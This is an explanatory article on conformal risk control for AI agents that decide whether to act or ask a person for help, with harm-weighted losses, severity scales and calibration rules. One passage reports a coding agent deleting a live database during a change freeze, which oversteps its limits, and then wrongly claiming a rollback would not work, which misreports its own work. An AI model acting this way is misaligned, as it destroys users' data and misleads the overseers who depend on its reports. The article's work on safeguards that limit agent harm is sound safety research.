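# Harm-weighted losses in conformal risk control for agents that act or ask for help

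## How a calibrated agent decides whether to act or ask

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing the setting of an automated system so that its average loss on new cases stays below a limit its designer picks in advance. The designer also decides what counts as loss. For an AI agent, a program that carries out actions in a kitchen, on a phone or in a company's software, harm is a natural choice. A job done safely might score zero points, a small mistake a few, and irreversible damage a great many. The setting is how confident the agent must be to act alone. When it is less confident than that, it stops and sends a help request, which asks a person, called the helper, to choose or approve the action.

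Answering help requests takes time and patience. A robot that checks every movement with its owner does no harm, but it also doesn't save the owner any work. Most of its questions would be unneeded help requests, meaning that its own choice would have done no harm. The agent therefore needs an evidence-based rule for when to ask.

Software can check some actions mechanically before running them, but for many others no reliable check exists, or the check takes too many resources. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a robot that receives an ambiguous instruction and cannot verify which reading the user meant. The designer can still vary how far the system relies on the language model, according to how reliable the model seems in each case. The agent proposes an action, gives it a confidence score and compares the score with a cut-off to decide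 whether to act or ask. An adjustable threshold, written λ, sets the cut-off, and a higher λ makes the agent ask more often.

The score is the weak point, because a language model can assign 0.9 confidence to its answers and still be wrong far more often than one time in ten. Calibration here leaves the score unchanged and sets the threshold using a record of past scores and outcomes.

### Setting a cut-off from past cases

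That record is the calibration set, a collection of past cases with known outcomes. The standard way to use it is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It starts with a trained model and n calibration cases that were left out of its training.

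1. For each calibration case, compute a score s: one minus the confidence the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Choose the error rate α that is acceptable. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q̂.
3. In a new case, keep every answer whose score would be at most q̂, which is to say every answer with confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

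The remaining answers form the prediction set. Miscoverage occurs when the set leaves out the correct answer, and the theorem behind the recipe bounds its probability by α. When the scores have no ties, this probability is also at least α − 1/(n + 1), so the recipe is not overly cautious.

Suppose nine calibration cases have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.85, and α is 20%. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q̂ is the eighth-lowest score, 0.62, and the cut-off on confidence is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the model gives the options in a new case confidences of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first option stays in the set, while confidences of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 would keep the first two.

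Nine old scores can limit the error on a tenth case if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could be put in any order without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed list, even though they are not independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability is the weaker requirement and the one the proof needs. When the new case's still unknown score is ranked together with the nine old ones, exchangeability makes it equally likely to hold any of the ten places. It is therefore among the lowest eight with probability 8/10, and whenever it is, it is no larger than the eighth-lowest old score, so the correct answer is in the set.

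The bound holds even if the model is poor. If its confidences are close to noise, the correct answers get high scores, q̂ rises and the sets become too large to be useful. Useful sets also require enough calibration cases. With nine cases and α at 5%, q̂ should be the score at position ⌈10 × 0.95⌉ = 10, but there are only nine scores, so the set has to contain every answer to guarantee the bound. With α at 1%, avoiding this takes at least 99 cases.

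### KnowNo, a robot planner that asks

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, turned this method into a rule for when to act and when to ask. Their system, KnowNo, is added to a large language model that plans a robot's next step from a written instruction. In their main example, the robot is told to place the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction fits both bowls, but the metal one could wreck the microwave or start a fire.

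KnowNo uses the model in two passes. In the first, the prompt contains a description of the scene, the instruction and some worked examples, and the model writes four candidate next steps that differ in meaning. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. In the second pass, the prompt presents all five as a multiple-choice question about which is correct, with the options lettered A to E. The software uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as the confidence score for that option. It scores letters instead of written-out plans because the probability of a plan depends heavily on the length of the sentence, so the scores would otherwise reflect length as well as uncertainty.

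To calibrate, Ren and colleagues sampled 400 scenarios, ran both passes and labelled the correct option in each, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. They then computed q̂ with the quantile formula. In a new scenario, the robot keeps the options with confidence of at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. The helper picks the correct option if it is among those remaining and halts the job if it is not. When the correct choice is "an option not listed here", the helper supplies the missing action.

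With the cut-off of 0.38 from the example above, if the robot's confidence were 0.50 for the plastic bowl and 0.42 for the metal one, both would stay in the set and the robot would ask which bowl to use. If its confidence were 0.30 for the plastic bowl and 0.60 for the metal one, only the metal bowl would stay in the set, and the robot would put it in without asking.

*CoFineLLM* (2025), a method for fine-tuning language models that plan for robots, still builds its prediction sets by the same procedure. Like KnowNo, it scores a multi-step mission by its worst step.

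### What the guarantee covers

If the helper always picks the correct option when the set contains it, a job can fail only when the set omits that option. A miscoverage rate of at most α therefore means that the robot completes at least 1 − α of its jobs. The basic theorem averages over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn, but a real robot runs on a single one, which may be unrepresentative. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues set a stricter error rate than the target alone would require. For a target of 85% completion and 400 calibration cases, their formula lowers the error rate from 15% to about 11%, which secures the target for 99 out of 100 calibration sets.

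The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration scenarios and the helper answers faithfully. The text the model reads must also mention every object that matters, and the arm must carry out the planned actions successfully, which it did about 86% of the time in the kitchen trials. Ren and colleagues also show that the prediction sets are as small as possible on average, provided the model's confidences equal the true probabilities. This result concerns the number of options the helper has to read, and they leave a rule that minimises the number of help requests to future work.

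Even when all the conditions hold, 1 − α is an average over all kinds of jobs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee the same rate in each individual situation without further assumptions about the data. The rate for rare kinds of cases can be much lower than the average. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) compared a single pooled cut-off with separate calibration for each class of case, across several data sets in which one class was rare. Separate calibration raised coverage of the rare class by 61.7 percentage points on average. The pooled cut-off had met its overall target largely through high coverage of the common class.

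Failures can also be more common among the jobs a robot does alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can fall well below its nominal rate among cases selected by the model's own output, and the jobs done without help are selected this way. Suppose a robot with an α of 15% faces 1,000 jobs, asks for help in 600 and gets a correct answer every time. The guarantee allows 150 failures, all of which may fall among the other 400 jobs. The robot would then fail at 37.5% of the jobs it did alone, and the guarantee would still hold.

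Miscoverage also lumps together outcomes that a user would never confuse. KnowNo's rule has four:

| Options that remain | What happens | Miscoverage? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one alone | The robot acts correctly | No | None |
| The correct one and others | The helper picks it | No | None |
| Several wrong ones, or none at all | The helper halts the job | Yes | An unfinished job |
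| A single wrong one | The robot acts wrongly | Yes | Anything from a misplaced cup to a fire |

A halted job counts as a full failure even though the robot has damaged nothing, so α overstates the danger here: the rate of wrong actions cannot exceed the rate of miscoverage. The bottom row is the serious problem. A robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf and a robot that puts a metal bowl in a microwave and switches it on have both left the correct option out of their sets, and each adds one error to the count.

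### From counting errors to weighing harm

A robot could meet KnowNo's target of completing 85% of its jobs while failing on every potentially unsafe instruction in the kitchen scenarios. Ren and colleagues drew those instructions evenly from seven types. One type was potentially unsafe, such as an instruction to place a bowl on the stove. Another was merely vague about location, such as a request to put the Coke in the drawer when there are two drawers. Each type makes up 14.3% of the jobs, so a robot that failed only on the unsafe type would complete 85.7% of them. There is no sign that the real robot behaved like this.

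A designer could reduce fires by choosing a smaller α. But to limit fires to one job in a thousand by controlling miscoverage, the designer has to limit all errors to that rate, including choosing the wrong drawer. This requires at least 999 calibration cases. It also lowers the confidence cut-off for every job, so the robot asks its owner many questions about shelves to be careful about metal.

A designer could instead hard-code a help request before each dangerous type of action, which may well be sensible for large payments. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, object that such fixed rules lack flexibility and nuance. In the microwave example, the same action is harmless when the bowl is plastic, but a rule based only on the type of action would make the agent ask for help every time it used the microwave.

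Feng and colleagues use a different loss for calibration. In their system, a trained model scores how risky the proposed tap or keystroke is. The agent executes the action if the score is at or below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise, a second model recommends that the agent think again, abort or ask the user to confirm. The loss is 1 if the agent executes an action that turns out to be unsafe and 0 otherwise, so harmless mistakes and refusals to act add nothing to the loss. They describe a limit of 1% as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula gives a slightly weaker guarantee, because it bounds the share of all proposed actions that are both executed and harmful. If the agent executes half of what it proposes, as many as 2% of its autonomous actions could be harmful within the same limit.

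This improves on miscoverage, but the loss is still yes-or-no. An accidental grant of location access and an unintended money transfer both give a loss of 1. The main loss in *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar safeguard for agents that call software tools, is also yes-or-no. The safeguard keeps a ledger of harmful events in five categories, including financial, irreversible and social actions, and the loss becomes 1 as soon as any event occurs. Yu and colleagues point out that the method bounds only the loss it receives, "so the choice of loss matters". Their definition of a ledger would allow values between 0 and 1, so harms could be graded by severity.

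Weighting errors by harm can change how much work a system may do unaided. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, sorted questions into three tiers of potential harm and compared equal weights with weights of 1, 3 and 9. On one data set, with the weighted error rate limited to 20%, the unequal weights roughly halved the share of the workload the models could answer. On another, the share rose slightly. Unequal weights reduce the share when the models' mistakes are mostly on high-harm questions, and increase it when they are mostly on low-harm ones. The figures assume a perfect choice of threshold, so they are not guarantees, and a language model drafted the tiers before the researchers reviewed them.

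The change needed, then, is to replace the yes-or-no error with a loss measured in harm and to bound its expected value. Each class of harm gets a number of points, its severity weight. The harm-weighted loss in a case, L(λ), is the severity weight of the harm the agent does when its threshold is λ, and zero if it does none. The expected value of that loss is the risk, and the highest risk the designer accepts is the risk limit, for which α now stands. Calibration has to find a threshold such that, in a new case,

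E[L(λ)] ≤ α.

Miscoverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set omits the correct answer and 0 otherwise, because the expected loss is then the probability of omitting the correct answer. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) presents conformal prediction this way, and Angelopoulos and Bates already direct readers to risk control for problems where "different mistakes cost different amounts".

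Suppose putting a cup on the wrong shelf has a loss of 1 and microwaving metal has a loss of 100. One robot makes 150 shelf mistakes in 1,000 jobs. Another makes 140 shelf mistakes and microwaves metal ten times in the same number of jobs. Both have an error rate of 15%, so miscoverage can't distinguish them. Their risks, or average losses per job, are 0.15 and 1.14, so only the first robot meets a risk limit of 0.2.

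In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved that a small extension of the quantile recipe achieves such a bound for any loss that has a maximum and never increases, in any individual case, when the threshold is raised. KnowNo's rule must be changed before a harm-weighted loss meets that last condition. KnowNo's q̂ corresponds to λ. When q̂ is low, the cut-off may exclude every option, so the robot asks for help. At a slightly higher q̂, the metal bowl may be the only option included, so the robot acts and causes harm. Always keeping the model's top option in the set fixes this. The set then starts with one option and can only grow, so raising q̂ can turn actions into help requests but never the reverse.

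## Turning harm into a number

The 1 point for a misplaced cup and the 100 points for a microwaved metal bowl were judgements that can't be proved mathematically. Building a harm-weighted loss takes four steps: list the harms the agent could do, group them into classes of similar severity, give each class a weight, and set B, the maximum loss for a single case.

### The office agent

An agent might have access to a small company's mail, bank account and files, which it uses to send messages, pay invoices and delete documents. Each action it proposes is one case, in which it either acts alone or asks for help.

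| Weight | Sending | Paying | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no harm) | The right message reaches the right person | A correct invoice | A file nobody needs |
| 1 (minor) | A colleague gets an old draft of a memo | A correct invoice, booked to the wrong budget | A file that is still in the recycle bin |
| 10 (serious) | A client gets a wrong quote, which takes most of a day to sort out | A supplier gets paid twice and refunds the money weeks later | A shared folder that takes most of a day to restore from a backup |
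| 100 (severe) | An outsider gets the staff's medical records | A large payment to a fraudster | The only copy of the company's accounts |

The weight depends on the outcome, so a deletion can fall in any row of the table.

A help request scores 0 because the loss counts only the harm the agent does by acting alone. The helper's time is counted separately. Scoring every request 0 is a simplification that fails where delay is dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a medical benchmark from written questions that physicians had sent to specialists, and included doing nothing as a comparison. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the advice of the AI systems they tested. Similarly, if an office agent asks about a tax payment an hour before the deadline and nobody answers, the request itself does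 harm. Raising the threshold can increase the loss in such cases, which conformal risk control does not allow.

Here B is 100, the largest weight. Calibration needs a maximum because the loss in the new case is unknown. As *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains, the standard method substitutes B for that loss and takes the smallest λ at which the sum of B and the calibration losses is at most (n + 1)α. A larger B therefore raises the minimum number of calibration cases. If the designer added a class with a weight of 10,000 for bankrupting the company, that minimum would rise about a hundredfold at the same α.

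One action can also cause several harms. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) scores agents by adding up a penalty for every rule violation and capping the total. The office agent's loss counts only the worst harm, so an email that contains both a wrong quote and the staff's medical records scores 100. Both methods stop distinguishing harms once the loss reaches its maximum, so leaking one medical record and leaking all of them can both score 100.

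### Borrowing a scale

MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012, has four severity categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Losses of at least $1 million are critical, those of at least $100,000 are marginal, and smaller ones are negligible. The thresholds rise by factors of ten, like the office agent's weights, but they are meant for weapons programmes, and a "negligible" mishap could bankrupt a small company. Engineers look up each category together with a probability level in a table, so the standard ranks severity but doesn't assign weights.

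Monetary costs can directly set the ratios between harms. In *CHOIR*, Rafe and Das (2026) calibrated predictions of injury severity on police records of Texas road crashes. One of their losses weights each injury level that a prediction set leaves out by its official crash cost, divided by the largest such cost, so that the loss runs from 0 to 1. This division doesn't change the selected threshold if the risk limit is divided by the same number. For example, weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100 with a limit of 0.2 select the same threshold as weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with a limit of 0.002.

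Other ways of keeping a loss between 0 and 1 can hide differences in severity. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose loss is the severity-weighted fraction of a patient's possible diagnoses that the system left out. If the system leaves out every possible diagnosis, the loss is 1 whether the conditions are all mild or all deadly.

Converting weights into working hours can help a company spot those that are too low. If a minor mistake by the office agent takes half an hour to fix, a weight of 10 stands for five hours and a weight of 100 for 50. Rebuilding the only copy of the accounts might take two people a month, or about 320 hours, which would justify a weight of 640. The example keeps 100 to make the arithmetic easy, but a real company should do this calculation before setting its weights. It would still need another way to weigh the leaked medical records,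 since the hours spent on apologies are a poor measure of the harm to the staff.

Safety tests for AI agents have their own harm scales. An early test, ToolEmu (2023), used one language model to imitate the tools an agent was calling and another to rate the risk of what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) instead grades actions that agents actually executed in a test environment with email, a calendar and files. On its seven-level scale, L0 is no harm, L1 is a blocked attempt, L2 is a reversible action that affects only the user, and L3 is an irreversible one. L4 actions affect someone else, L5 actions give someone new access, and L6 is an escalating chain of harmful actions.

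These levels are ranks, and using them as weights would be a mistake because nothing in the scale implies that L4 is twice as bad as L2. The order may not fit a given company either, because an unwanted calendar invitation to an outsider ranks above the permanent deletion of everything the user owns. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) has a scale from 0 to 100 that looks more like a loss, and its instructions tell the rater to consider reversibility and scope. But a score of 25 means that the agent was slightly confused and did no harm, while 100 means that it fully carried out the harmful behaviour, so an average would give four harmless cases the same weight as one fully harmful case.

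Even published weights need care. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe medical errors 1:8:24. They searched a grid of weights for a region where small changes hardly altered the ranking of the AI systems, then took the lowest weights that met their standard of stability. This is a sensible way to build a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Stable rankings also give little assurance that calibration results will be stable. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, steep weights halved the workload the models could handle, yet the ranking of the methods on the same data barely changed between equal and steep weights.

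The weights in a harm-weighted loss should reflect how many minor mistakes are as bad as one severe harm. The designer can ask the people responsible for the office how many minor mistakes they would accept to prevent one severe harm. If they say a thousand and a minor mistake has a weight of 1, then a weight of 100 for the severe harm is too low.

### What can be undone

Many scales combine the size of a harm and its permanence into one score. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, gives 1 to 3 points for minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 for irreversible harm that kills nobody, and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic harm. On that scale, deleting the only copy of a shopping list falls in the middle band because it is irreversible. A payroll failure that leaves 500 people unpaid for a week and is later corrected doesn't clearly fit any band, because it is reversible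 but not minor.

It is better to judge the size of a loss and whether it can be repaired separately, then combine them. If someone can repair the harm, its score covers the repair plus any damage in the meantime; otherwise, the score is the full value of what is lost. A permanently deleted shopping list then scores 1, and a large database that the company restores by evening may score only 10.

An irreversible action is not harmful if it is correct. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Similarly, paying the right invoice may be just as final as paying the wrong one, but it scores 0.

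A well-known case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a harm is permanent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent made by the company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then wrote to Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier version, would not work, but it did. In a post reproduced by the news site LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had been wrong and that he had got the data back.

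A labeller who relied on the agent's messages would have given this case 100 points, while one who checked them would probably have given it 10, for the disruption and the hours of recovery work. Evidence about recovery used in calibration should therefore come from an actual attempt to recover, and never from the agent that caused the damage.

The score also depends on when someone notices the harm. Replit's Core plan includes seven days of history for live databases, according to the company's *Data recovery* page. The same deletion could therefore be a serious harm if the customer discovers it on the sixth day and a severe one if they discover it on the eighth.

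Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the others. It can restore a deleted file but has no effect on what a stranger has already read in an email. Restoring a file can also cause damage. In experiments with text files, putting back a saved copy erased work that another person had added after the agent's edit. Only a procedure that merged the two versions kept both the restored text and the other person's work, and it had to leave overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

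Compensation falls between exact restoration and permanent loss. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which studies agents that operate apps through the screen, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. It counts deleted account archives and completed financial settlements as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. Irreversibility then depends partly on cost, which fits the idea of counting repair costs as harm. *POLAR* (2026) goes further and scores reversibility by degrees.

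Krakovna and colleagues offer a mathematical definition. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability with which the agent, starting from state x, could ever reach state y. The simplest measure of irreversibility is one minus the probability of getting back to a baseline state. This takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the current state x with the baseline b across the set S of all possible states:

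d(x; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0), summed over every state s in S.

In words, it is the average loss of access to all the states the agent could have reached from the baseline.

Suppose the office agent can delete files that nobody can restore, and a state is a list of which files still exist. Deleting one file rules out half of all such lists, so d = 1/2. Deleting two gives 3/4, and deleting k files gives 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The measure grows with the damage but soon flattens out: ten files score 0.999 and a hundred score almost exactly 1. It also gives the tax records the same score as an old lunch menu. Attainable utility, a related measure that Krakovna and colleagues discuss, replaces states with a set of goals, so it can reflect some notion of value. For an office, a table of harms with recovery costs is far more practical, but the formal work is useful because it exposes a problem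 in choosing a baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step, rather than with the state of the world when the agent started work. Using the starting state as the baseline also penalizes the agent for permanent changes that other people make. In one of their simulations, this gave the agent an incentive to take a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Labellers can also compare an action with doing nothing. If a file was due for automatic deletion that night, an agent that deleted it at noon has done little harm.

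The comparison has to run far enough into the future to include delayed harm. A vase that an agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still intact, and a bank balance is unchanged on the day the agent schedules a wrong payment for Friday. Feng and colleagues showed their labellers only the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed tap or keystroke, to keep later information from leaking into the training of their risk model. This may be enough to label an action safe or unsafe, but a harm-weighted loss may need more, because a labeller often has to know whether the backup worked to tell a 10-point harm from a 100-point one. One solution is to show the later outcome to the people who label the calibration set, but not to the model that scores the actions.

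### When labellers miss severe harm

The guarantee concerns the harm that labellers recorded. Suppose they miss a share m of the severe harms. If the true severe-harm frequency is f, the recorded frequency is at least (1 − m)f, and it is higher if they also mark some harmless cases as severe. Calibration that keeps the recorded frequency at or below p therefore guarantees only that

f ≤ p/(1 − m).

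If p is 0.2%, the true frequency of severe harm could be 0.25% if labellers miss a fifth of severe harms, or 0.4% if they miss half. A larger calibration set does not help, because labellers would miss the same share of severe harms in it. The expected loss is also underestimated, because a severe harm recorded as minor adds 1 point to the total instead of 100.

Records of harm can realistically miss half the cases. Rafe and Das cite a study that linked crash reports in North Carolina to hospital trauma records and found that the police had identified only about 50% of serious injuries. National comparisons found much closer agreement about deaths, which are much harder to overlook. In an office, too, some harms are easier to miss than others. Someone will notice a missing €50,000, but a confidential file emailed to a stranger may never come to light.

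The value of m has to apply to the harms that occur when the agent acts alone at the chosen threshold. The agent is confident in these cases, and a confident mistake may look more like normal work than a hesitant one does. An m estimated from all the agent's proposals could therefore be too low.

A designer can estimate m by auditing cases that labellers marked as less than severe, but even a careful audit can leave m very uncertain. Say a calibration set has 10,000 cases, of which labellers correctly marked 20 as severe. A careful audit of 500 randomly chosen cases from the other 9,980 finds one more severe case. That suggests labellers missed about 20 in total, so m is around 50%. If the audit had found none, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about 60 missed cases, and m could be as high as 75%. Auditing the cases where a missed severe harm is most likely, such as emails to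 outside addresses, gives more information for the same effort.

The rule for settling disagreements also affects m. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each option and counted an error as severe only if all three agreed. Otherwise they moved it down one class, to keep a few stray ratings from driving the results. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instead used the more severe label when two clinicians disagreed. Suppose each rater recognises a severe harm 90% of the time, independently of the others. Three raters then all recognise it 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the unanimity rule misses 27% of severe harms, while the more-severe rule with two raters misses 1%. A 0.2% limit on recorded severe harm therefore allows 0.27% actual severe harm under the first rule and about 0.2% under the second. The second rule produces more false alarms,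 which make the agent ask more often, but it is the better choice when the purpose is to bound severe harm.

### How far people and models agree

Labelling thousands of cases by hand is slow, so designers are likely to use language models as judges. Models and people agree well on which harms are worse. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, had two models rate hazards from 1 to 10, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. People then compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels and agreed with the models' order in 28 (93.3%). A third model judged every pair from different levels and agreed with the order in 84%.

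Raters agree less on amounts than on order. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated harms to disabled people in prompts for language models. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha on the severity questions was between 0.43 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Calibration uses the amounts, so agreement on the order is not enough. A table of examples like the office agent's should help, because deciding whether a folder was restored from a backup depends less on personal taste than choosing a number does.

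Owiredu-Ashley's results support this. Three models from different companies graded 188 recorded episodes using written definitions of the seven levels, and reached an alpha of 0.91. Each matched a rule-based program's level exactly in at least 86% of episodes. Yet all three graded every escalating chain as L4 when the program gave L6. Their grades reflected the email to an outsider but not the deletion that made the harm worse. Because all three made the same mistake, it lowered their agreement with the program but not with one another, so checking that several models agree would not have revealed it. Errors like this carry over directly into m.

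Percentage agreement can also mislead when one label is much more common than the others. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's judgements of harm in simulated counselling sessions with those of human annotators. The model agreed with one annotator on 86.8% of items, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.327. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, because both marked most of the items as harmful. An office agent can present the same problem when severe harms are rare. If they occur in 0.2% of cases, a judge that never gives the severe label is right about severity 99.8% of the time, but it misses every severe harm, so its m is 100%. A more useful measure is the share of known severe harms that the judge finds.

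Experts disagree too, which limits what anyone can expect of a model. Wu and colleagues' automated grader matched physicians' labels with a kappa of 0.804, while the physicians matched each other at 0.784. On the easier question of whether an action can be undone, Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft labels for 148 software tools with the labels one of them chose on review, with help from an AI. Only 75 matched, and in 67 of the other 73 the reviewer chose a less reversible class, often because of different assumptions about who might have seen the change or who could repair it. Benchmarks can make agreement look better than it would be in practice. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests how models trade off safety against business goals, found that perceived harm varied widely between scenarios and built its main test from those that people clearly saw as harmful. A calibration set has to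 keep the doubtful cases, because the agent will meet them.

### Harms to different people

The office agent's table puts an employee's medical records and a company's money on one scale. Many people would object that no number of double payments is as bad as a leaked diagnosis, particularly when the company gets the savings from automation and the employee bears the harm. The choice of raters also matters. In *DisaBench*, each rater gave the highest scores to the categories closest to their own disability. A finance department setting the weights may well weight a leak differently from the people whose records could leak.

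MIL-STD-882E has the same difficulty, since it puts one death and a loss of $10 million in the same category. Wu and colleagues avoided it by asking physicians to rate only medical harm to the patient and to ignore costs. That works for a benchmark, but an office agent that pays invoices has to take money into account.

A designer can instead set separate limits. The company might accept an average financial loss of €2 per action and, independently, at most one leak of personal data in 10,000 actions. It then doesn't have to decide how many euros a leak is worth, and lower financial losses cannot offset more leaks. Learn-then-test can calibrate several such limits at once. However, the losses have to stay separate throughout. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* scores tool use and access to resources in separate channels, but then takes an unweighted mean of the channel scores, which puts them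 back on one scale.

Separate limits can also protect groups of people. When Rafe and Das used one threshold for all drivers, every model's prediction sets contained the recorded injury level 90% of the time overall. But the rate was at most 86.8% for motorcyclists or people without seat belts, and for one model it was 37.4% among people without seat belts. Calibrating each of four groups separately brought every model to about 90% in every group.

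Separate limits answer only part of the objection. Each limit still needs a number, and allowing one leak in 10,000 actions is a decision about how much risk other people should bear. Harms to different individuals also still add up within a single limit. Separate limits do remove the need for exchange rates that nobody can defend, but they require more data. Rafe and Das had enough, with 8,386 calibration records in the smallest group of their main comparison. In an earlier study of theirs, on social surveys, some groups had as few as 32, and calibrating them separately made the balance between efficiency and fairness worse.

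## Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Once every harm has a weight, the designer needs the lowest threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below α. A higher threshold would also meet this limit, but the agent would ask for more help than the limit requires. To find the threshold, the designer needs to define precisely how the loss in one case depends on λ.

### The act-or-ask loss

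Let c be the office agent's confidence in its proposed action, between 0 and 1, and let w be the severity weight of the harm that action would do. The agent acts if c is above λ and asks otherwise. The act-or-ask loss is

L(λ) = w if c > λ, and 0 if c ≤ λ.

Suppose the agent proposes, with confidence 0.83, to pay a supplier a second time, which is a serious harm with w = 10. The loss is 10 at every threshold below 0.83 and 0 at thresholds of 0.83 or higher. For a correct payment, the loss is 0 at every threshold.

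As with the modified KnowNo rule, a higher λ can only turn actions into help requests. The loss is therefore monotone, provided that the agent fixes its proposal and score before comparing the score with λ. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, make the same argument about a language model that either answers a question or replies that it doesn't know. The answer doesn't depend on the threshold, so a higher threshold can only replace answers with abstentions. Their loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and the harm-weighted version replaces the 1 with w.

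The phone-app safeguard of Feng and colleagues uses a risk score instead of a confidence score, so calibration means finding the largest safe threshold. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Risk Training* that the two conventions are equivalent once the parameter is reversed.

Calibration requires w for every proposed action, including those the agent would not have carried out. Records from an agent that already asks for help are incomplete because the helper chose the action whenever the agent asked, and nobody saw what the agent's own choice would have done. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by recording agents that run in a test environment without any safeguard, then working out where each threshold would have stopped them. An office could instead have the agent propose actions for old tasks without executing them, and ask labellers what each action would have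 done.

### The rule and its assumptions

Write L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) for the losses in the n calibration cases and Lₙ₊₁(λ) for the loss in the new case. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that:

- the n + 1 cases are exchangeable;
- no loss exceeds B;
- each loss is monotone, so it never rises when λ rises;
- each loss is right-continuous, so at a threshold where it drops, it already has the lower value;
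- at the most cautious setting, λ_max, no loss exceeds α.

The rule is to choose λ̂, the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold passes, λ̂ is λ_max. The theorem states that E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α.

The act-or-ask loss is right-continuous because the agent asks when c equals λ. In the double-payment case, the loss is therefore 0 at a threshold of exactly 0.83. If the agent acted when c equals λ, the loss would be 10 at 0.83 and 0 at any higher threshold, so no smallest threshold would give a loss of 0. The last assumption also holds, because an agent with a threshold of 1 always asks and its loss is always 0.

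A loss that can be positive even at the most cautious setting needs more care. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to controllers built from written requirements, keeps the condition that this setting must be safe in every case. Yeh and colleagues require only that the expected loss at this setting be at most α, which is too weak to keep the expected loss of the chosen setting within α. Suppose there is one calibration case, B is 1 and α is 0.5. Harm has a loss of 1 and occurs with probability 0.5 at the cautious setting and 0.75 at a bolder one. The rule picks the bolder setting whenever the calibration case shows no harm at that setting, which has probability 0.25. The expected loss is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5625, above α.

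The designer must also fix the scoring model, the labelling rules and the weights before calibration, so that the loss is the same function of every case. Lowering the weight of a leaked medical record from 100 to 50 because no threshold passed would invalidate the guarantee. The designer can otherwise choose the weights freely.

### Why the bound holds

The proof compares λ̂ with a threshold that nobody can compute in practice, because it depends on the loss in the new case.

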